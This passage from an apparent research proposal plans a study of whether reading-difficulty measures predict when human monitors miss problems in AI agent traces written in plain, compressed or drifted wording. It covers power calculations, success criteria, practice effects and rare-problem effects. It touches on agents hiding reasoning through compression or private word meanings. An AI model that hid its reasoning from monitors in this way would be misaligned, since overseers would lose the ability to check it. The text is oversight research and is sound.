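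*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows how treating repeated runs as independent can make a difference look statistically significant. One AI code-review setup found a planted defect in 22 of 24 attempts, and another setup did so in 14 of 24. If the attempts had been independent, the p-value would have been 0.017, which is usually enough to claim a difference. But the attempts were three runs on each of eight cases, and in most cases a setup found the defect either every time or never. A test that used cases as the unit of analysis gave a p-value of 0.0625. Kwon concluded that the study needed 12 to 25 cases rather than more runs.

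More monitors cannot always make up for too few excerpts. No matter how many people judge the 48 flawed texts in one wording, their judgements are equivalent to no more than 48/ρ independent ones. That limit is 240 if the correlation ρ is 0.2, but 120 if it is 0.4, which is below the 136 required. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because comparing versions of the same excerpt removes part of the variation. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend simulating the study from pilot data rather than using formulas like this one.

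Brysbaert and Stevens also recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition to detect reaction-time differences of about 15 milliseconds. Eye tracking would yield far more, because there would be 288 readings of each wording's sound texts and most of those texts contain hundreds of words.

Other questions need more data. To detect a rise in false alarms from 10% to 20%, the researchers would need 196 independent judgements of sound texts per wording, or 392 if clustering doubles the variance. To get that many, they would have to combine judgements from monitors with and without a time limit, which gives 576. Testing whether the time limit makes the effect of wording 15 points larger takes about twice as many judgements in each group as testing a simple difference of 15 points. The study is too small for that, so any such result would be tentative and need testing in later work.

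### What would count as success?

The researchers should publish their criteria before they collect any data. To judge practical value, they could estimate how many misses a developer would prevent by sending the most suspect quarter of texts to a second monitor. If the quarter chosen using simpler scores contains 35% of the misses, adding reading measures might have to raise that share to 45% to justify the extra work.

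| Result | Conclusion about reading measures |
|---|---|
| Monitors miss more problems in texts that measure as harder, and the measures improve predictions for new excerpts by the agreed amount | Supported |
| The measures predict misses, but no better than length, the autorater or readers' ratings | Weakened, since cheaper scores would do |
| The measures predict how often monitors flag a text, whether or not it has a problem | Weakened, since they reflect caution rather than skill |
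| Harder wording clearly slows readers, but the results rule out a 15-point fall in hits | Refuted as a guide to large losses |
| Monitors miss many more problems in some wordings, but reliable reading measures don't identify which ones | Refuted |
| The four versions take about equally long to read and have similar surprisal, or the measures are too noisy | No conclusion |

Finding no effect would not by itself show that there is none. If monitors found 80% of the problems in both plain and compressed text, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −9 to +9 percentage points. That would rule out a 15-point fall but not a 5-point fall, which could still matter to a developer.

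The result may also depend on the kind of text. Reading measures could predict monitor error on compressed text but not on text that gives familiar words new meanings. In that case, a developer could use them to look for compression but would need another way to find private meanings.

### Practice, excerpts and rare problems

Monitors will improve with practice, and by the fortieth text they may have learned to search for approvals and deleted files. Each monitor should therefore get the texts in a different random order. Each excerpt also needs its own unfamiliar terms, or monitors would soon learn the drifted vocabulary.

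The excerpts may be easier than real traces even when the problems are realistic. An editor who needs a passage that makes sense by itself tends to choose an orderly one, where the rule and the sentence that breaks it are close together. Researchers can reduce this bias by picking passages at random and rejecting only those that nobody could judge in isolation. They should report how many they rejected.

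A more serious difference is that half of the texts contain a problem, while most real traces probably don't. People miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than when the same cancers appeared in a set where cancer was common. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets in laboratory searches where at most a tenth of the images contain one.

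These studies used images, so the effect may be larger or smaller in reading. The effect may also depend on feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, medical professionals and novices classified blood cells as normal or abnormal, and rarity had little or no effect without feedback. The main study should therefore give readers no feedback once the practice texts are done, and should not reveal how many texts contain problems.

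A follow-up could copy the hospital study by slipping plain and compressed texts into monitors' regular work. If one text in 20 had a problem, testing 288 flawed texts in each of the two wordings would take 11,520 judgements, or 576 hours at three minutes each. The follow-up would be worth that time only if the main study had already found that reading measures predict misses.
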